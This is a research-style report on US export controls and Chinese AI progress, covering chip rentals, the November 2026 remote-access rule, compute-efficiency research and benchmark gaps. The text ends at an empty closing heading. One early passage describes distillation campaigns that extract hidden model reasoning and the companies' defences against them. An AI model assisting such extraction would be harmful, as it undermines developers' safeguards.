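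The most valuable outputs are the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer, which American companies now mostly hide. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested their value by training one version of a student model on a stronger model's full reasoning and another on the summaries and final answers that users can see. The first generally did much better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an organised attempt, begun by early July 2026, to extract this hidden reasoning.

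OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences that autumn. OpenAI says it has closed thousands of accounts linked to distillation in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes several layers of protection, from training models not to reveal their reasoning to tracking networks of accounts. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent.

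The companies have also restricted who can use their models. Anthropic's updated policy on excluded regions took effect on November 12, and on November 20 OpenAI began requiring approval for outside services that give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

These figures come from companies that compete with the Chinese labs, and OpenAI is also asking Congress for stricter export controls. The companies can measure only the copying they notice and test only the attacks they think of. The best outside evidence that the defences work is a delay at Z.ai, which had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay.

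It is unclear how far the chip controls pushed Chinese labs towards distillation, because copying is attractive to any developer that is behind. Copying also makes the follower wait for the leader's product, as the Soviet policy of copying IBM did. Labs can improve on what they copied with their own training, but that takes compute.

### November 2026

American officials had been investigating Megaspeed for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. In early November, leaks revealed a relationship between Huang and a Megaspeed executive, and Huang resigned from Nvidia. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after hearing from Nvidia's top lawyer and put off blacklisting Megaspeed for months.

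On November 15 the department announced a rule on remote access to AI chips, and it took effect on November 19. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). On November 23, hours after Nvidia's board brought Huang back, the department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Companies now need a licence to sell them American technology, which officials will normally refuse.

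The official notice bases the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), from the blog Bot Mutiny, points out that the notice does not state that any of them diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### What the new rule closes and leaves open

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator that starts serving such companies later needs a licence too. Licences are required for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American-headquartered company and the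 exporter files reports. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to get advanced chips made at foreign factories.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance in one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. The bureau calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. On that many chips, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would have taken nearly five months instead of 54 days, and V4-Pro's would have taken over 14 months at the same efficiency. A lab below the threshold can still run experiments and serve customers, but it would struggle to train a leading model before the model was out of date.

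Several kinds of access remain:

- The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what users see on social media or in online shops.
- Officials will consider licences case by case, so they may approve some large rentals.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.
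- The government has delayed a separate rule that would extend Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones it until January 10, 2027.

The rule does not cover model outputs, so the limits on distillation depend on the American companies. It also does not affect chips already in China, which will keep working for years. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may still change the threshold or the exemptions.

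The market still reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that some data centre operators that had signed up Chinese customers now want to get rid of their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused lending for related projects. The Business Times reports that Asian operators are looking for American customers instead, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, to $7.19. Rental prices move for many reasons, but one would expect them to fall if Chinese customers were leaving the market.

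### Why 2027 is a better test

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* says Chinese developers are "suddenly confronting a dire future" because the American government and American AI companies are acting at the same time against tactics the developers have long relied on. Closing several routes together may matter because, in Commey's model, each closure adds more delay than the last. If three independent routes would each take a year on average, the average wait with all three open is four months. Closing one adds two months, and closing a second adds another six. These numbers are only an illustration, since the fastest route sets the wait in the model, while real supplies of chips add up. Still, the first four years of controls may be a poor guide to what happens when few alternatives are left.

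Nobody knows what Chinese labs would have released in 2024 without the controls, but some of their plans from before the November rule are now public, so their releases in the coming months can at least be compared with those plans. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the new limits on computing could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to the source in the Reuters story carried by The Business Times. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor would then arrive around July 2027 or later instead of January. Among larger companies, Tencent has said its next model will be late, and Alibaba does not expect its cloud business to return to its previous growth rate until 2028, according to EconoTimes'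 *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

Delays of this length would be good evidence of slowing only if they occurred across several labs, because AI companies often miss their own deadlines and labs that would gain from looser rules have a reason to blame the rules. The causes would also be hard to separate. GLM-5.5 was already late a week after the remote-access rule took effect, when existing data centres still had almost three months to comply, so most of that first delay must have had other causes, including the defences against distillation. Comparing Chinese labs' progress with their earlier plans would be more useful than comparing the best Chinese and American models, because the gap between those models also widens when American labs speed up.

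Redirection would show up in how Chinese labs build their models. More of them might train flagship models on Huawei's chips from the start, design smaller models that perform as well as larger ones, or generate their own reasoning data instead of collecting it from American models. DeepSeek's plan to train V5 on Huawei's chips would be weak evidence because it predates the rule. A similar switch by Moonshot, which has relied on foreign Nvidia chips, would be much stronger evidence.

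Z.ai may already have provided an example of a lab getting more out of a smaller model because it can't finish a larger one. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion, about the size of the delayed GLM-5.5. But the release came four days after the rule took effect, so Z.ai must have started work on the design earlier. Like the processor in TaihuLight, GLM-5.4 was nearly ready before the restriction it appears to be a response to, though the older chip shortage may still have encouraged its development.

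The test also depends on enforcement. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a compromise between strict controls and a deal with Beijing, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. If officials license most of the existing rentals in February, Chinese labs may keep enough access to maintain their old schedules and methods. If Moonshot released a successor to Kimi K3 in January, trained on rented Nvidia chips, that would suggest the rule had not yet done much to slow or redirect the company.

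## Can better algorithms replace missing compute?

A Chinese lab that can no longer make up for missing compute by renting, smuggling or copying has to use the chips it has more efficiently. Better methods can close the gap only if its researchers can find them with few chips and the methods work well on few chips. Most of the evidence on both conditions comes from labs with plenty of compute. It suggests that researchers have often found new training methods with little compute, but that the methods that saved the most compute over the past decade help large training runs much more than small ones.

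### What today's methods cost to find

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their direct predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the chips that ran them. Some of the most important innovations took very little compute. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Their experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100 between them.

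Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no computation. They reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so nobody has to train a model to check them. Some of these still need many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides the data needed for training among many chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

About half of the innovations would have been possible with only eight H100s. The same is true for researchers limited to the computation used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough chips. The effect of a limit may be even smaller than calculated, since researchers could have run smaller experiments or run them for longer.

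The computation used to develop new algorithms is growing, however. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, total computation rose 2.53-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used rose 2.14-fold, while the computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A lab with 760 H100s, roughly the threshold in the American rule on rented chips, could still run those experiments in about six weeks at the efficiency of DeepSeek-V3's training. These figures measure what researchers used, which may be more than they needed, because people with more chips tend to run bigger experiments.

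Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each innovation built on, and most of the later work to check that a method still helps in a large model. These omissions could be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and reports similar ratios for Chinese companies. Most of the rest went into experiments. DeepSeek's check of its 8-bit training method used about 6,000 times as much compute as all the experiments in the Transformer paper. A good idea may therefore take little compute to try, but finding out which of many ideas are good enough for a flagship model takes a lot.

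The list also covers only published pre-training methods. It omits methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published, as well as reinforcement learning, which now uses much more compute than it did when Barnett collected the data.

### Can researchers stand in for experiments?

A lab with too few chips could try to compensate with more researchers, who might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. How well this works depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the labs changed their mix of compute and staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

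The estimate of σ depended heavily on the measure of research compute. With compute measured in raw operations, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. With compute measured by the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

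The reason is that compute became cheaper while training runs became much larger. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth and a lab gives its researchers 100 times as much of it. Measured in raw operations, the lab has responded to the lower price by using far more compute per researcher, as one would expect if the two were substitutes. But suppose its main training runs have also grown 100-fold. A nearly full-sized experiment now takes 100 times as much compute and costs ten times as much as before. The lab can run only as many of these experiments as it used to, yet it keeps paying for them instead of relying more on its researchers. Measured in nearly full-sized experiments, experiments and researchers look like complements.

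Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. This counts against the estimate of 2.58. However, they had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every lab. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data. Accounting for training compute also accounts for research compute, so prices can explain only changes in the number of staff. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed much over time.

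The value of σ makes a large difference to a restricted lab. Suppose a lab loses 90 percent of its research compute but keeps all its researchers, and compute and researchers start with equal weight in Whitfill and Wu's formula. The lab keeps 46 percent of its research effort if σ is 2.58, but only 10 percent if σ is zero.

In the second case, a lab could avoid the slowdown by also making its training runs 90 percent smaller. Experiment size in the formula is relative to the lab's own largest models, so the lab could run as many near-full-sized experiments as before. Its research would continue at full speed but would focus on how to train smaller models. The restriction would thus redirect the lab's research, and the value of that redirection would depend on how much better small models can get.

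Later work has not settled the value of σ. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses 0.61, taken from a general model of AI automation, and allows for values from 0 to 0.83. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest experiments in which labs randomly vary how much compute and staff teams get. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

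Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025, but AI agents now do a growing share of it, and they run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents did all of a lab's research, a lab that lost 90 percent of its compute would also lose 90 percent of its research labor, and it would keep only 10 percent of its research effort whatever the value of σ. China's supply of skilled researchers would then do less to offset a shortage of chips than it did in 2024.

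### Savings that grow with scale

The usual evidence that algorithms can replace compute is that the compute needed to reach a given performance has fallen rapidly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models and estimated that this requirement had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. By 2023 the saving had reached a factor of about 22,000. Their main model treats progress as equally fast for small and large training runs.

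In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced this saving. They trained small language models with one modern component replaced at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same performance. Most components saved less than half the compute. A newer way of encoding the positions of words, for instance, was 1.44 times as efficient as the one in the original Transformer.

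Gundlach and colleagues found that four improvements made since 2017 together reduced compute needs only 1.33-fold, although multiplying their separate effects would predict a 3.55-fold reduction. Even replacing the kind of model that preceded the Transformer with a modern Transformer gave only a 7.9-fold reduction at this scale. Adding other papers' estimates for methods they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

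They argue that the savings are missing because a method's compute-equivalent gain can depend on the size of the training run, so they write the gain as a function, *f*(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches its performance with C/*f*(C). If a method halves the compute needed at every scale, *f*(C) is always 2, but for other methods it rises with C.

The main example is the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues found that the reducible part of a model's error, the part that more training can remove, falls in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the saving gives

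*f*(C) = constant × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ constant × C^0.28.

Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. In experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. The estimated advantage at the scale of 2017's models was about 77-fold.

The second example is how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended that most of any increase in compute go into a larger model. With ten times the compute, a lab would make its model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that labs should increase both equally, to about 3.2 times their previous size for the same increase in compute.

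Gundlach and colleagues then combined these effects for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of total gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two changes both depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total. Better data and other omitted methods may explain some of the remaining difference from 22,000.

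*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reaches a similar conclusion from smaller tests. Methods that worked with little compute reduced the amount needed by up to a factor of 3.5, but the most valuable methods depended on compute. The paper concludes that export controls may slow AI progress but cannot fully prevent it.

### Cheap to find, expensive to use

The Transformer appears in both Barnett's list and Gundlach's table. It was among the innovations that took the least compute to develop, and it accounts for most of the compute savings in large training runs. Even a small Transformer clearly outperformed an LSTM, so a lab with very few chips could have discovered the architecture, but that lab would have received only a small part of the benefit.

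The mistake about model size and data was harder to notice with less compute. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive implies that following the 2020 advice wasted only about a fifth of a lab's compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but almost three quarters in a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The advice was wrong partly because the OpenAI researchers had based it on small models. A lab with too few chips for full-scale tests, as DeepSeek had with V3, is more likely to miss this kind of error.

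Mixtures of experts may be another case. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that they cut compute by a fixed factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from a research organisation, cites two later studies, one of which found a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP. Although these estimates differ, the saving grows with compute in both studies. If they are right, the design that saved DeepSeek the most computation saves even more for an American lab with a larger training run.

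It is less clear whether reinforcement learning also depends on scale. A model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before it can learn from its successes, so the method may barely work in small models. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale but finds no conclusive evidence.

### Extrapolating from tiny models

The 352-fold figure for Transformers is extrapolated far beyond the scale of the experiments behind it. The Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. By the rule of thumb for training compute, their largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 training run in their table used about 65,000 times as much compute.

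Over such a wide range of compute, a small error in the exponents greatly changes the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, while holding performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP to the measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without this constraint, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every case, so the finding that scale matters is much firmer than the estimate of how much it matters.

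The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but few have tried the same for LSTMs, so better training settings might narrow the gap. Scientists once thought a simple training procedure was much worse for Transformers than the usual one, but careful tuning removed most of the difference.

Even if the exponents are right, Chinese labs are large enough to get much of the gain from better algorithms. With the *f*(C) above, a lab with a tenth of a rival's compute gets slightly more than half of the rival's compute-equivalent gain from Transformers, while a university group with a thousandth of the compute gets about a seventh. For DeepSeek or Moonshot, the more important question is whether new methods would keep arriving if their compute stopped growing.

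Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach's figures to estimate that, if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the compute needed for a given performance would have halved about every 13 months, compared with about every seven months with the historical growth in compute. At the slower rate, a lab with a tenth of the compute would need about 43 months to make up the difference through better methods alone. At the faster rate, it would need about 23 months. Most of the progress at the slower rate came from a single invention, the Transformer, so there is little reason to expect that rate to hold steady.

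Rates like these also depend on the method used as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs. They estimate that the same models offer a fixed twofold saving over ordinary Transformers, so the yearly gain disappears when Transformers are the baseline. A forecast that a restricted lab will need only a third as much compute each year as the year before may therefore include gains that came from building larger models, which is difficult for a restricted lab.

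### What would researchers have invented under scarcity?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs. In an appendix, they illustrate the most extreme version with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

in which C now stands for an AI system's capabilities, A for the quality of the available methods and T for training compute. If A is 100, a lab with a T of 10 reaches a capability of 10 × 10 = 100, while a lab with a T of 100 reaches 10,000. The smaller lab gains nothing from further improvements in its methods until it gets more compute. If AI progress worked like this, redirecting research towards better algorithms could not make up for a lasting shortage of chips.

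But they also suggest that labs may have invented methods for large training runs because the labs expected to have more compute every year. A researcher at such a lab has little reason to look for a method that works best on a fixed number of chips, since the lab will soon have more. Researchers without much compute have little reason to develop a method that needs an enormous training run, which they couldn't test anyway. This is induced innovation, as in Acemoglu's model.

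If this explanation is right, the history of AI from 2012 to 2023 is weak evidence of what a restricted country could achieve. Gundlach's results show how much the methods researchers invented help small training runs, but researchers facing a permanent limit might have invented different ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect that such researchers might find ways to make "ever better use" of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Barnett makes a similar point about the 36 innovations, nearly all of which come from a period when leading labs had plenty of compute.

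Data filtering may be one such method. Forethought cites a study which found that carefully filtering the training data improves models trained with little compute but becomes harmful with enough compute, at which point a lab does best to use all the data. A restricted lab would have good reason to work on filtering, while a lab that expected to have far more compute might not bother.

Nobody has observed a leading lab under a strict and lasting compute limit. Chinese labs come closest, but their training runs have kept growing, and smuggled and rented chips gave them reason to expect more growth. University groups, which have always been short of compute, provide mixed evidence. They have contributed many efficient methods but have not matched the leading models, and they can build on open-weight models that others paid to train.

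Forethought describes how progress could be either fast or slow when compute is fixed. Each increase in scale may make new methods worthwhile, which researchers gradually discover. If a restricted lab has already found most of the methods suited to its scale, its progress will slow. If its compute grew quickly just before the limit took effect, it may still have many left to find. Chinese labs reached their present scale only recently, so it is plausible that they still have many methods left to find.

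### An efficient method also helps the rival

Even if a restricted country finds much better methods, it might not catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" lets everyone, including the companies with the most compute, do more with what they have.

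If a Chinese lab has a tenth of an American rival's compute and invents a method that doubles what it gets from each chip, it can do as much as if it had a fifth of the rival's compute. Once the rival adopts the method too, the ratio returns to one tenth. The Chinese lab still reaches its next goal sooner, so the method reduces the delay caused by the controls, but the American lab also moves further ahead. If the method works better at a large scale, the rival benefits more. By Gundlach's estimates, ten times as much compute reduces the reducible error of an LSTM by 14 percent and that of a Transformer by 19 percent, so the switch to Transformers made a lead in compute more valuable.

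Pilz and colleagues describe conditions under which the smaller developer could still catch up. For some tasks, further improvements to a model eventually stop being useful. Software has recognised more than 99 percent of handwritten digits correctly since the early 2000s, so extra compute gives little advantage on that task. A restricted country could reach that level later and then perform equally well. But in a direct contest, such as between a hacker and a defender, even a small lead might remain decisive.

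Developers can also keep a method secret. This could help a restricted lab, but so far secrecy has mostly favoured American labs. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that leading developers had become reluctant to publish their methods, which now spread mainly when employees change companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish much of their work, so American labs can learn more easily from them than Chinese labs can from OpenAI or Anthropic. If Chinese labs stopped publishing, their methods would reach American labs more slowly, though American labs have enough compute to find many of the same methods themselves.

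A method that works only in small training runs could narrow the gap even if everybody knew about it, because an American lab with a large run would have no use for it. Like a machine built for Indian cotton, though, it would help mainly while the shortage lasted.

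## Has China's AI been slowed, redirected or both?

Most of the evidence so far comes from individual companies, and almost every case fits more than one explanation. Researchers have also tried to measure Chinese AI as a whole by counting software projects, papers and patents, testing models, and adding up chips. The counts suggest growing Chinese interest in open models and in saving compute, but they don't establish that the controls caused it. Most tests put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, a gap that could exist whether the controls slowed China a lot, a little or not at all.

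### Copied code after new controls

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for redirection on the code-sharing website GitHub. They counted forks, copies of a project that programmers make in their own accounts, usually to use or modify it. They compared activity in the weeks around the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and around the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking.

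Around these dates, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers linked to China and by 0.012 among developers linked to the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other software to account for changes in overall GitHub activity.

The weakest part of the comparison is that they used the time of day to decide who was Chinese, counting every fork made before 18:00 as Chinese and every later one as American. If the times are in Greenwich time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group covers 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, but also the whole working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. A surge of interest in language models in London or Bangalore would then be counted as Chinese.

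Other events also happened around the same time as the controls. For example, DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rules, which may have led programmers to copy language-model projects that month. Even if the controls did cause a rise, it would show what software developers wanted to use, not necessarily what the leading labs were researching.

Jin and colleagues counted AI papers from 2022 to 2025 on six topics related to scarce compute, including compression (making a finished model smaller), efficient inference, and fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters. After the third quarter of 2022, the number of Chinese papers on these topics rose relative to the number of American ones.

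But Jin and colleagues compared numbers of papers, not shares of each country's research. Suppose China publishes 100 papers on compression in a quarter and the United States publishes 80. If China's total output then doubles and America's grows by half, the difference rises from 20 papers to 80, even if researchers in both countries divide their time as before. They also report that China's AI output grew sharply relative to America's. These topics also became more useful everywhere as models grew and more companies published their models for others to adapt.

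Hanlon's study of cotton handled this problem better by comparing patents for the machines that Indian cotton needed with patents for other textile machines. A similar study of AI could compare the share of Chinese research devoted to efficiency before and after the controls, or compare labs that had stockpiled chips with labs that had not.

### A turn towards open models

Jin and colleagues also argue more broadly that the controls encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models. A company that fears losing access to American technology has good reason to prefer a model it can run and modify itself. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in one family in 2024, and Z.ai and Moonshot moved from partly open to more open strategies.

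The chip shortage may also have encouraged Chinese labs to release their models openly. A lab that publishes its model lets other companies run it on their own chips, so the lab can gain users without having the compute to serve them. But companies that are behind and need users often release their models openly, as Meta did with Llama. The Chinese government was also promoting open collaboration by 2015, seven years before the chip controls. The controls probably strengthened an existing policy.

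Open models also change how much a delay matters. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A company summarising documents may not care that its model is seven months old, but a military planning a cyberattack might.

### Patents and research spending

Patent studies should be better at separating cause from coincidence, but the available ones don't address AI chips directly. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields that American restrictions covered with fields they did not, before and after the restrictions and across patent offices. In the affected fields, Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 percent relative to Chinese applications at the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual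 Property Organization. Applications at those two offices also fell.

The paper's explanation is that Chinese companies had less reason to invent for the American market after losing part of it. This is Acemoglu's market-size effect, and it counts against the idea that pressure always stimulates invention. Patent applications abroad are a poor measure of total invention, though, because a company that no longer expects to sell in America may stop patenting there without inventing less.

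*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) uses language-processing software to link 6.7 million patents filed in China to the scientific papers that probably inspired them, and then measures which countries those papers came from. It finds that Chinese inventors have come to depend more on Chinese science. That could be a response to American restrictions, but rapid improvement in China's own science would probably have the same effect.

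Causal evidence on Chinese companies' research spending is even scarcer. More of it would be valuable because companies that spent more on efficiency could have been doing more research in total or moving money from other projects. In Acemoglu's model, only an increase in total research would speed up invention.

### How many months behind?

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to reach the scores of earlier American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run its own tests on DeepSeek's V4-Pro (CAISI, 2026) and on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released in June (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). NDTV reports figures for Chinese open-weight models from CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

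| Models | Estimate by | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models, most of 2025 | UK AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's data, as CAISI interprets them | about 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | about 6 months, or 4 in cyber tasks |
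| V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |

CAISI's method comes from school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−δ))). CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then finds the American model with the most similar ability. V4-Pro scored 800 on its scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4-Pro's. V4-Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

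The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. In its own report, DeepSeek puts V4 three to six months behind in reasoning, which is less flattering than its test scores.

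Kimi K3 shows a similar contrast, with China level in one skill and well behind in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit known software flaws, while the best American models did so about 20 times on average. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

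METR, an American evaluator, measures AI models by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the models can complete. This would be a useful check, but METR's newer data set included no Chinese models, according to *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues from older data that a Chinese model could match a leading Western one by trying each task twice. A model that succeeds 40 percent of the time would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts. In practice, a model often fails twice for the same reason, and somebody has to check which attempt worked.

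### How the gap has moved

The gap between American and Chinese models seems to have narrowed since 2023, though not steadily. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, estimates from Epoch AI's chart that the difference in scores was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 that November. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The gap shrinks whenever a Chinese lab releases a strong model and widens with the next American release, so the choice of months affects how much it appears to have narrowed.

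The scores are also imprecise. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, with a margin of error from 140 to 153. The bottom of that range is just below OpenAI's o3-mini, released that January, and the top is just above GPT-5.2, released in December. Most models have narrower margins, but an error of a few points can change the estimated gap by several months.

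Some widely reported figures express the US-China AI gap as a percentage of benchmark scores. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index also found the gap largely closed. Such percentages shrink when both countries' models approach the maximum score on an old test, even if one country remains months ahead on harder work.

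Since the November restrictions, commentators have expected the gap to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a lag of up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a personal newsletter, expects the American lead to grow to nine months, from three to six. These are forecasts, since few models trained under the new restrictions have come out yet.

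### Why a steady gap proves little

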